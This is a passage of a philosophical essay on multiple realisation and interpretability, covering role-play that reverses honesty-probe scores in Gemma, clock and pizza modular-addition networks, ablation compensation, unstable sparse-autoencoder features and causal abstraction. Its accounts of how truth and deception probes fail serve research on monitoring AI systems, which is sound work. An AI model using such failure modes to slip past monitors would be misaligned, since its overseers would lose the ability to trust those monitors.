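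That difference is crucial for the thought log that Chalmers proposes. He lists supposition as an attitude alongside beliefs and goals, as when someone supposes that it is raining to work out what would follow. A log entry reading "believes it is a god" after the chakra conversation could be badly wrong if the model was only supposing it. The reversed score would still be useful if it could be logged under the right attitude. Chalmers expects that researchers may have to refine familiar categories such as belief for AI systems, and "accepts while in this role" seems a good candidate for a new category.

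He starts from what Donald Davidson and David Lewis called radical interpretation. In Lewis's version, the interpreter knows all the physical facts about a person and tries to work out what the person believes, wants and means, all at the same time. A truth probe is meant to read off one attitude by itself. The argument between two copies of a model shows why this is difficult, because we can interpret the probe's score only if we also know which side the model is playing and what it is trying to do.

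### Stating the range of contexts

Defenders of probes can reply that no instrument works everywhere. A developer could state the contexts a probe is for, train it on examples from across that range, and check it on others. Von Klinski and colleagues provide the best support for this reply so far. Most earlier probes did well when true answers came from an ordinary assistant and false ones from a character, but many failed when both kinds of answer followed the same role instruction. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, one honesty probe fell from an AUC of 0.982 to 0.201. But the probe trained partly on forced wrong answers never averaged below 0.900 in any of the three models.

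But the range has to include the conditions that make probes fail, which are hard to know in advance. In Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe was nearly perfect on all three of the researchers' tests for known confusions, such as mistaking the likely answer for the true one, but its AUC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the same role instruction. The researchers' own probe was weakest on fictional characters, with an AUC of 0.693 for a British wizard in Gemma 3. They tested only single exchanges, so their evidence doesn't cover long conversations.

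A developer might try to detect such failures during use by inserting a few questions with known answers into a copy of the conversation and checking that the probe still gets them right. In Gemma, the probe would have passed this check on generic questions while being wrong about chakras. The questions therefore need to be about the conversation's topic, and developers will not always know the answers.

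## Whether the same content has different realisers in different networks and components

Gemma's truth scores reversed within a single network whose weights stayed fixed. The same content might also have different realisers in two separately trained networks, in which case a probe built for one model may not work on the other. It might even have different realisers in two parts of one network, so monitoring only one layer may miss it.

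### Two networks that learned about dogs and fish

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, built two small networks as part of an argument that people may not have beliefs at all. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each sentence was encoded as 16 binary digits, eight for the subject and eight for the rest, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also classed "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in its training data.

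Network B learned the same 16 propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". If each proposition had its own place in a network, we might expect B to look like A with one addition. Instead, the differences between their weights were many and widespread. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Common sense treats beliefs as separate states that can act one at a time. Suppose a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and there is normally a fact about which one did.
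2. In Network A, each weight helps to store many propositions, and each answer depends on many weights. It makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur contributed to a particular answer.
3. Countless networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and they have nothing in common that a theory of neural networks could use in its laws. They are just "a chaotically disjunctive set".
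4. If human memory works like this, there are no beliefs as common sense understands them.

Ramsey and his co-authors left open whether human memory does work like this.

Some critics looked for the beliefs in the activations. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" always produces the same four hidden-unit values, (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues replied that a network has only one such pattern at a time, whereas a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. This is a good reply if the question is where standing beliefs are located, but it matters less for monitoring a language model, where the beliefs of most interest are those active at the moment.

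Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that a belief can be a separate cause without being a separate structure in the network. Similarly, geneticists say that a certain gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, even though the complicated chemical structure that realises the gene probably has no special significance in biochemistry. Egan also cites a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread across the network.

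The third step has a further weakness, because it compares the networks by their weights. Listing Network A's four hidden units in a different order moves most of the numbers to new places in the list but changes none of the network's answers. The four units can be listed in 24 orders, so two lists of weights can look very different even when the networks don't differ in any way that matters. Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks also had different weights, but the distances among their activation patterns were similar. Many networks can share a pattern of distances, and a theory can describe it. However, such a pattern doesn't give each proposition its own separate state, so it is a better answer to the third step than to the second.

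### Clocks and pizzas

Nobody worked out exactly how Networks A and B reached their answers. Researchers have since got much further in explaining how networks do modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to add modulo 59. They concluded that networks with perfect accuracy could be using different algorithms. Both of the main algorithms first place each number on a circle. If there were 12 numbers instead of 59, each step around the circle would be 30°, so 1 would be at 30°, with coordinates (0.87, 0.5), and 2 would be at 60°, with coordinates (0.5, 0.87).

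The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

x = cos 60° cos 30° − sin 60° sin 30° = 0

y = cos 60° sin 30° + sin 60° cos 30° = 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is the position of 3.

The "pizza" algorithm takes the average of the two points instead. This gives (0.68, 0.68), which is at 45°, half the correct angle. The sum 7 + 8 also equals 3 on this clock, and the midpoint of 7 and 8 is at 225°, directly opposite. The midpoints of all the pairs that add up to 3 lie on one line through the centre, so the network has to identify which line a midpoint is on. The areas nearest to each line look like slices of pizza. This method doesn't need to multiply one input by the other, only to take absolute values, which simple artificial neurons can easily compute.

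The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The scores that the two algorithms give to a candidate answer c reflect this:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the size of a step, which is 30° in this example. The clock algorithm always gives the correct answer a score of 1. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 2 + 1, 0.26 for 5 + 0 and 0 for 7 + 1.

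Real networks reduce the problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, while a clock network with three got 100%. They also found that the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the pizza network's scores on single circles, and the clock formula for about 75%.

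Which algorithm a network learned depended largely on its attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those with weak attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Some networks may have learned a mixture of the two, and only 34% of the one-layer networks met the researchers' criterion for having circles.

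If this analysis is right, the two networks are a clear case of one content with different realisers. Both represent that the sum is 3, but they compute it in substantially different ways. A probe that read an angle of 90° as "3" would work on the clock network's result. Applied to the pizza network's midpoints, it would read 45° as 1.5 and 225° as 7.5, although both angles correspond to a sum of 3.

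### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza networks are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies, for example, that you can identify any number from 0 to 11 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. If the remainders are 1 and 3, the number is 7.

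A network can do something similar with waves. Let the correct answer be 0, as in 7 + 5. One group of neurons gives each candidate c a score of cos(90° × c), which is highest for 0, 4 and 8. Another group gives it cos(120° × c), which is highest for 0, 3, 6 and 9. Only 0 is in both sets, so it has the highest total:

| Candidate | First group | Second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
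| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Because 59 is prime, no wave divides the numbers into equal sets like these. Each group of neurons instead favours numbers that are close together in the order its wave gives them, and the correct answer still gets the highest total when enough groups add their scores. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard graph-search method that programmers can implement with different data structures.

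Their theory implies that the number of different waves a network needs should grow only logarithmically with the modulus. The number they found in clock, pizza and simpler networks matched this prediction well. In many networks, they could also replace the neurons' values with fitted waves without losing accuracy.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and argue that clock and pizza networks hardly differ. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the two that Zhong and colleagues had associated with clocks and pizzas. They also examined a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In its first layer after attention, neurons that shared a wave frequency formed a disc, as they did in a pizza network. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Networks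 that received the two numbers side by side, without attention, instead formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut), but adding the right pairs of coordinates turns the torus into the same disc.

The statistics support part of this claim. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most, then measured how far apart the designs were. The clock and pizza designs were less than 0.04 apart, while each was at least 0.17 from the side-by-side design. But Zhong and colleagues had also measured whether small changes to the two inputs affect the scores in the same way. On this measure, the clock and pizza designs were 0.78 apart, more than half their distances from the side-by-side design (1.24 and 1.35). So Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are wrong to conclude that the clock and pizza designs are very close on every measure. The networks share more than Zhong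 and colleagues thought, particularly in the first layer, but they are not the same.

Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends partly on the level of detail, as it did with hunger in humans and octopuses. All networks that get every sum right fit the description "adds modulo 59", and hardly any two have the same weights. A description between these extremes is more informative if it predicts something. The abstract algorithm predicts roughly how many waves a network needs. The description of a network as a pizza predicts which sums it will get wrong if it loses all but one of its circles. Both descriptions can be correct, in which case the networks share a kind at one level and have different realisers at the level below. Moving a probe from one network to the other requires the lower-level description.

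### More neurons or fewer

The number of neurons that carry an algorithm can also vary. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to add modulo 31. To find out how many neurons in the first layer were doing the work, they measured the strength a<sub>j</sub> of each neuron's connections to the next layer and calculated an effective number:

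N = (Σ a<sub>j</sub>)² / Σ a<sub>j</sub>²

Four neurons with strengths of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective number of 16/4 = 4. If the strengths are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the effective number is 16/10 = 1.6.

With a standard training method, about 154 of the 256 neurons were effective. When the researchers gave every neuron a learning signal of the same size, the number rose to about 254. Accuracy on sums held back from training fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. Both networks used the same kind of waves, and a formula fitted to each network's scores gave the right answer to every held-back sum.

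By Shapiro's standard, these networks are probably like the steel and aluminium corkscrews, because the number of neurons makes no difference to the method of adding. Using more neurons did make the networks more robust when the researchers deleted some, but those that used fewer learned subtraction about twice as fast.

Sager and colleagues also took networks already trained to add and continued training them with the other method. The addition came to rely on more neurons or fewer, while accuracy stayed above 95% throughout. So further training can change a network's realisers even if its algorithm stays the same. A developer who had listed the neurons involved beforehand would need to check the list again, but a description in terms of waves might still be correct.

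### When other layers compensate

Researchers use ablation to test whether one part of a network can take over from another. They remove a component's output, or replace it with something uninformative, and see what changes.

In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues used ablation to study how Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, recalls facts. They compared a layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the correct answer's score, with its total effect, which is how much that score falls when the layer is removed. If a layer adds 10 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 3, other layers must have made up the remaining 7. Other layers typically made up about 70% of the direct effect. This was surprising because the model was trained without dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random and so encourages it to develop backup components.

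There were two causes. Some later attention layers added more to the correct answer's score than before, and some of the last layers, which normally lower this score, lowered it less. Only the first cause looks like one realiser taking over from another. If a late layer normally subtracts 4 points but subtracts only 1 after the ablation, it accounts for 3 of the 7 points without having started to carry the missing information.

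In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda examined smaller components, single attention heads, in several families of models. They found that compensation for a removed head was usually incomplete and varied a lot from prompt to prompt. They also found a more mundane cause of compensation, which could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect. Before a model chooses its next word, it rescales the final activation vector, roughly by dividing it by its length. Suppose the final vector is (4, 3), where the first number favours the correct answer. Its length is 5, so the answer's score is 4/5 = 0.8. If we remove a head that had contributed (2, 0), the vector becomes (2, 3). With the old length the score would fall to 0.4, but the new length is about 3.6, so it falls only to 0.55. More than a third of the loss is recovered without any other component compensating.

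Compensation is therefore not always multiple realisation. It depends on whether a second component carried the content before the ablation, began to carry it afterwards, or never carried it. A component that already carried the content would be a second realiser at the same time, while one that began to carry it afterwards would resemble Endicott's cases in which another part of the brain takes over after an injury. But a brain may need weeks to reorganise, whereas a language model can compensate while producing a single word, without any change to its weights.

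Compensation also complicates the tests that functionalists would use. If a researcher removes a pattern and the model's answer doesn't change, the model may still have been using the pattern and compensated for its loss. Measuring the pattern's direct effect and checking whether later layers behave differently after the ablation can help detect this.

### Tools that disagree about one network

Researchers often compare networks by the features that sparse autoencoders find in them. But two autoencoders can find different features in the same network, so finding a feature in one network and not in another does not by itself show that the networks represent things differently.

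In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only their random starting values. In one test on Llama 3 8B, each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% of these were shared across the different starts. They found the same kind of disagreement in several layers of three language models, although some kinds of autoencoder were more consistent than others. Since the language model was identical each time, differences in its realisers could not have caused any of the disagreement.

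A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. One autoencoder has learned the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has learned (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). They describe the same activation vectors as follows:

| Activation vector | First autoencoder | Second autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 and 4 | 5 and 0 |
| (5, 0) | 5 and 0 | 3 and 4 |

Both descriptions are exact. Training favours descriptions that use few features, so the second autoencoder does better on the first vector and the first autoencoder does better on the second vector. If the network produces vectors like these equally often, neither autoencoder is better overall, and the random start may determine which one training produces.

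In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence that something like this happens in real models. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another autoencoder trained from a different starting point. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and many responded to rare details of spelling or wording, but as a group they reflected structure that did recur. In a simulation with known true features, the autoencoders could find the right plane (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) without agreeing on the directions within it. If the realiser is the plane, it may stay the same even though every autoencoder divides it differently.

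The number of features an autoencoder is allowed also affects what it finds. Patrick Leask and colleagues showed in 2025 that larger autoencoders find some features that smaller ones miss, and replace others with more specific ones. They also trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, to see whether these could be broken down. A feature for Einstein was roughly a combination of features for scientists, Germany and famous people. They concluded that autoencoders do not find a network's basic units.

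Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. This seems right, but it doesn't make a particular autoencoder useless for monitoring. If one of its features reliably detects deception, it doesn't matter that another autoencoder would have divided the activations differently, as long as the developer keeps using the first one. The problem arises when comparing models. If two autoencoders trained on one model share 30% of their features, finding that autoencoders trained on two different models share 28% is hardly evidence that the models differ. A researcher should train several autoencoders on each model and check that they differ more between models than within each model. Interventions can then test whether the models use the features. It also matters how loosely the method matches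 features, since a loose enough match could make almost any two models look alike.

### Drift in brains

Neurons in animals can change what they respond to over days or weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift. One possible explanation is that the animal's surroundings are never exactly the same twice. In 2025 Jason Climer, Daniel Dombeck and colleagues tested this by having mice run through the same virtual environment day after day, with carefully controlled sights and smells. They recorded hippocampal cells that become active when a mouse is in a particular place. The set of cells that responded to a given place still changed over time, though the more excitable cells tended to be more stable.

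A language model in ordinary use does not drift like this. Its weights are fixed, so the same text should produce practically the same activations next month. The closest parallel is further training, as in the networks whose work shifted to more or fewer neurons.

Other neurons have to get useful information from the cells that drift. This is easy if the drift doesn't change what those neurons respond to, as when the vector changes from (3, 4) to (5, 2.5) and the score along (0.6, 0.8) stays at 5. If the vector changes to (5, 0) instead, the score falls to 3, and the neurons that read it have to adjust. They could switch to the direction (1, 0), for example, which would give a score of 5 again.

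When a language model is trained further, its later layers can adjust to changes in the earlier ones, but a probe fitted beforehand can't adjust because it isn't being trained with them. The probe may become less accurate even while the model answers exactly as before, so good behaviour after an update is no evidence that an old probe still works. The developer has to test the probe again on sentences with known labels.

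## How freely a network may be mapped onto the concepts it is said to represent

When a probe stops working after an update, a developer can refit it. They can also interpret a neuron one way in English text and another way in French. In both cases they track the same content by changing the mapping from activation patterns to contents. But someone who can change the mapping whenever they like might find any content in any network. Philosophers faced the same problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

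### Rocks and walls

Putnam proposed that mental states are functional states but later argued against the idea. As the philosopher Shagrir explains, Putnam claimed to prove, in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of states, like the quotation machine). John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If they were right, a rock would have the same functional organisation as a person, so functional organisation could hardly explain why only the person has thoughts.

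Putnam's argument relies on a rock never being in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings constantly affect it. Suppose a quotation mark reaches the quotation machine at the end of each minute, so that the machine goes through the states A, B, A, B over four minutes. Call the rock's states in those minutes r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>, r<sub>3</sub> and r<sub>4</sub>. If we define A as "r<sub>1</sub> or r<sub>3</sub>" and B as "r<sub>2</sub> or r<sub>4</sub>", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B.

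Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objected that states such as "r<sub>1</sub> or r<sub>3</sub>" are arbitrary lists and that the rock does not support the right counterfactuals. If no quotation mark had arrived at the end of the first minute, the machine would have stayed in A, but the rock would still have gone on to r<sub>2</sub>, which we have labelled B. A system implements the machine only if it would make the right transition from every state for every input, including inputs that never arrive. Chalmers also required the system to have parts whose causal relations match those among the parts of the computation.

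Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the sequence of states an automaton goes through as it runs a program. This would be little use to someone monitoring an AI system, who wants to know what it would do with new inputs.

### Swapping part of a network's state

In a neural network, researchers can test counterfactuals by changing some activations and letting the rest of the network run. *Causal abstraction* is a formal relation that holds when such interventions on the network match interventions on a simpler model of what it computes. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard define it using two mappings. One, τ, translates states of the network L into states of the simpler model H. The other, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions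 on H. For every intervention i that ω covers, the following must hold:

τ(Run(L<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(H<sub>ω(i)</sub>)

Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change into the simpler model and running that model.

Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. A simple model of how to do this computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

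An *interchange intervention* can test whether a network does the task this way:

1. Run the network on two circles and two smiling faces. Both pairs match, so the answer is "yes".
2. Run it on a circle and a square, and a smiling face and a frowning face. Neither pair matches, so the answer is "yes" again.
3. Run the first input again, but replace the activations that supposedly carry "the first pair matches" with the corresponding activations from the second run.
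4. Compare the output with the simple model's prediction. In the model, the first pair now fails to match while the second still matches, so it predicts "no".

If the network outputs "no", this is good evidence for the model, because the network did not output "no" for either of the original inputs. If the replaced activations had carried only the final answer, the output would have stayed at "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the model agree.

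In 2024, Geiger and other colleagues could match a trained network to this model only after rotating the axes. This kind of test therefore depends on the translation the researchers allow, as well as the simple model they have in mind.

### Two bits

Let two hidden units hold x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, each of which is 0 (off) or 1 (on). Suppose a linear probe for whether exactly one unit is on gives a positive result whenever w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + b is above 0. It classifies (0, 0) correctly only if b is 0 or less, and it classifies (1, 0) and (0, 1) correctly only if w<sub>1</sub> + b and w<sub>2</sub> + b are both above 0. Adding these last two gives w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + 2b > 0, and since b is not positive, w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + b must be above 0 too. Any choice of weights and b that classifies these three cases correctly therefore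 gives a false positive when both units are on.

A non-linear mapping has no such difficulty:

d = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 2x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>

Here are the values of d, with the outputs of two networks that both have these hidden units:

| x<sub>1</sub> | x<sub>2</sub> | d (exactly one is on) | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
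| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |

The first network outputs only whether at least one unit is on, which doesn't require computing d. But we can describe it as following an algorithm that first computes d, which is 1 if exactly one unit is on, and then outputs "yes" if d = 1 or x<sub>1</sub> is on. If the translation includes d, the network passes every interchange test for this algorithm. For example, we can take the value d = 1 from the input (1, 0) and put it into the run on (0, 0). Since x<sub>1</sub> is off, d can be 1 only if x<sub>2</sub> is on, so we set the units to (0, 1). The network then outputs "yes", which matches the algorithm's output.

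This mapping makes the meaning of the second unit depend on the first. If x<sub>1</sub> is off, d is 1 when the second unit is on, and if x<sub>1</sub> is on, d is 1 when the second unit is off. We had to do the same to read the neuron that swapped its values between English and French. If x<sub>1</sub> is 1 for French text and x<sub>2</sub> is 1 when that neuron's value is high, then a quotation is open when exactly one of them is 1. The second network adds a closing mark in just those cases, so it depends on d. If we ban all mappings like d, we will miss this content in the second network, but if we allow them all, we will also find "exactly one is on" in the first network, which never uses it.

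### From causal variable to representation

Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that a system's inputs and outputs already have content, and ask what gives content to the states in between. Their answer uses the three conditions that Levinstein and Herrmann took from Harding. In the picture task, the activations that stand for "the faces match" carry information about the faces, and the network uses this information to answer. The activations can also misrepresent the faces. If a researcher sets them to "don't match" while both faces are smiling, they are wrong, and so is the network's answer.

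Mistakes that the network makes by itself raise the same problem as the choice between "horse" and "horse or cow at night". If the network treats one particular pair of different faces as matching, a model that makes an exception for this pair fits the network better than the simple model. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that we might still prefer the simple model because of its simplicity, or because the larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it.

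They also describe a circuit with one part for whether the first pair matches, another for the final answer, and none for the second pair. The two parts have the same value exactly when the second pair matches, so we can still read "the second pair matches" from the circuit with a suitable translation. They accept that the circuit implements the two-step algorithm in a minimal sense, since the translation shows how to control it. But they doubt that we should explain the circuit's success by saying that it represents whether the second pair matches.

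### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any translation at all, they can match a network to any algorithm for the task it performs. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
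3. At every layer, there is some activation vector that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign one to each step of the algorithm and leave at least one spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

Under the second assumption, the activations always identify the input, so a mapping can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and label the activations accordingly. After a swap, the third assumption guarantees that some activation vector will make the network give the answer that the algorithm predicts, and the mapping can be set up to select that vector. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the result as a stronger triviality argument than the older ones, because a causal requirement such as Chalmers's doesn't block it.

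The theorem requires the algorithm to give the same answers as the network, so it does not show that every network has every content. For example, nobody could use it to show that a network that adds numbers is playing chess. But it does not constrain the steps between input and output, where researchers look for beliefs and goals.

Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that violate the fifth assumption. In one task, a language model reads a short story that introduces two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. The algorithm's single intermediate step records whether the giver was the first or the second person introduced. The researchers trained non-linear mappings on a million swaps and matched this algorithm perfectly to models of four sizes (31 to 410 million weights) whose own weights were still random. These models cannot do the task, so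 the algorithm cannot explain how they do it, and the mapping must have supplied the ability they lacked.

The training and test sentences in this experiment differed but used the same names. When the researchers tested the mappings on new names, they could still match the algorithm perfectly to the trained model, but could no longer match it to the same model before training.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one it used. The task was to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", where each letter stands for whether a certain pair of inputs matches. One algorithm works out "p and q" and "q and r" separately. Another works out "p or r" and then checks whether q is also true, which always gives the same answer. In a network trained to use the first algorithm, linear mappings fitted that algorithm perfectly but reached only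 about 75% accuracy on the second. With non-linear mappings, the difference almost disappeared.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The problem also has sources other than strange mappings. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to detect whether exactly one of its two inputs is on. There are several ways to do this. A network could check that at least one input is on but not both, or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". Because the network was small, the researchers could try to list every explanation of a given type.

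They found 85 circuits, parts of the network that could each do the task perfectly without the rest. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. When they started from two algorithms instead, they found 159 places in the network that passed every interchange test, with at least one for each algorithm.

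Even simple mappings can give the same neuron different interpretations. A neuron with two inputs might have a value of 0 when both are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. If we count values above 0.25 as "on", the neuron represents that at least one input is on. If we count only values above 0.75, it represents that both are on.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the researchers trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, at least up to four functions. This fits Cao's point that a richer function limits what can perform it, and it gives some hope that large models allow fewer interpretations than these tiny ones. But Méloux and colleagues rightly say that this would have to be demonstrated.

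Some of these explanations are less opposed than the total suggests. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but both might be true, because a network can carry the same content in two places at once. Two explanations that give the same neuron different contents are harder to accept together.

### Linear and simple mappings

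The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings. Besides being convenient, this restriction reflects how networks use information. A neuron in the next layer typically starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so it can read linearly encoded information in a single step. In the two-bit example, the restriction gives the right result for the first network but the wrong one for the second, because no linear mapping of the two units can account for a neuron whose meaning reverses in French. A later layer might store d along a separate direction, where a linear probe could find it, but a monitor on the earlier layer would miss it.

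Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks that learned to repeat sequences and stored them in a non-linear form, but they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear realiser in a large language model trained on ordinary text. Sutter and colleagues found that linear mappings followed the performance of their largest model fairly closely as it learned to name the recipient. This inclined them to favour the linear representation hypothesis, though they could not justify the inference formally. The experiment with the known algorithm is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers had trained the network to store the algorithm's steps in separate neurons, where a linear mapping was almost bound to find them. Linearity is a sensible first guess about how a network stores something, but it is mostly a convenience when treated as a rule about what a network can represent.

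One compromise is to allow a separate linear mapping for each context. This would work if the contexts were English and French, but if every conversation counts as a new context, it will again allow almost any mapping.

Requiring mappings to be simple might rule out arbitrary ones. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, points out that a list of consecutive integers can "implement" any computation if we pair the first step with 1, the second with 2, and so on. The mapping then only lists the steps, so whoever wrote it had to get the computation from somewhere else. This is a principled reason to reject mappings that contain the answers the system was supposed to provide. "Reverse the neuron in French" is one short rule that covers every French passage, whereas a separate rule for each conversation would be more like the list of integers.

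Deciding how complicated a mapping may be is much harder. Sutter and colleagues recall that researchers who used probes long debated how to balance accuracy against complexity and never settled the question. Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation by choosing the simplest, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. Preferring simple mappings is therefore principled, but any precise limit on their complexity is chosen for convenience.

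### New inputs

A mapping should also work on inputs that nobody used to find it. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who has learned the picture task with shapes and faces and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she represents whether two things are the same, she should be able to do the task with arrows in place of faces. If she can't, her internal state represented sameness only within a narrower range. They argue that this requirement is principled because we want explanations partly to predict what a system will do in new circumstances.

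The experiment with new names shows that testing a mapping on unseen examples can work in practice, because it ruled out the mapping for the untrained model without ruling out non-linear mappings in general. In the picture task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that begins by copying the first input. Their non-linear mapping was about 50% accurate on unseen examples, but when they trained it on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, probably because it had memorised them.

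Some context-dependent mappings can meet this requirement. For example, the rule "reverse the score when the model has taken on a character who denies the facts" makes predictions about characters nobody has tested yet, whereas a list of past conversations in which to reverse the score does not.

Researchers still have to decide how different the new inputs should be. The untrained models passed the test with new sentences and failed it only with new names. New inputs also can't distinguish two readings that agree on every possible input. The two-bit example has only four inputs, and d is correct for all of them in both networks.

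### Use by later layers

The first network differs from the second in what later layers do with the hidden units. Interchange interventions are supposed to reveal this difference, but a flexible enough mapping can pass these tests even on an untrained network. Swapping activations, like steering, can also work through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary use, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in work that Méloux and colleagues discuss. Defenders of the method replied that researchers can still use its explanations to predict and control the network. That may be enough for steering a model, but monitoring requires interpreting what the model does when nobody intervenes.

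We can tell the two networks apart with the simpler test suggested earlier for the quotation neuron, in which we change only one unit and look at the output. In the second network, the unit has opposite effects in English and French. In the first network, switching on the second unit changes "no" to "yes" when x<sub>1</sub> is off and has no effect when x<sub>1</sub> is on. Nothing in this network's behaviour supports reading the second unit in reverse when x<sub>1</sub> is on.

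The same approach helps with the neuron that takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1. The neuron represents that at least one input is on if the next layer treats 0.5 like 1, and that both are on if it treats 0.5 like 0. If the next layer responds differently to all three values, the neuron seems to represent how many inputs are on, and both original readings were wrong.

Of the four requirements, this one is the most principled for a functionalist, because it follows from the idea that a state's role fixes its content. It suggests accepting a different reading of a pattern in a new context only if the network's behaviour there depends on the pattern in the way the new reading implies. To read Gemma's truth scores in reverse after the chakra conversation, one would therefore have to show that Gemma then treated high-scoring claims about chakras as false. If Gemma acted on those claims instead, reversing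 the scores would hide a change in what Gemma treats as true.
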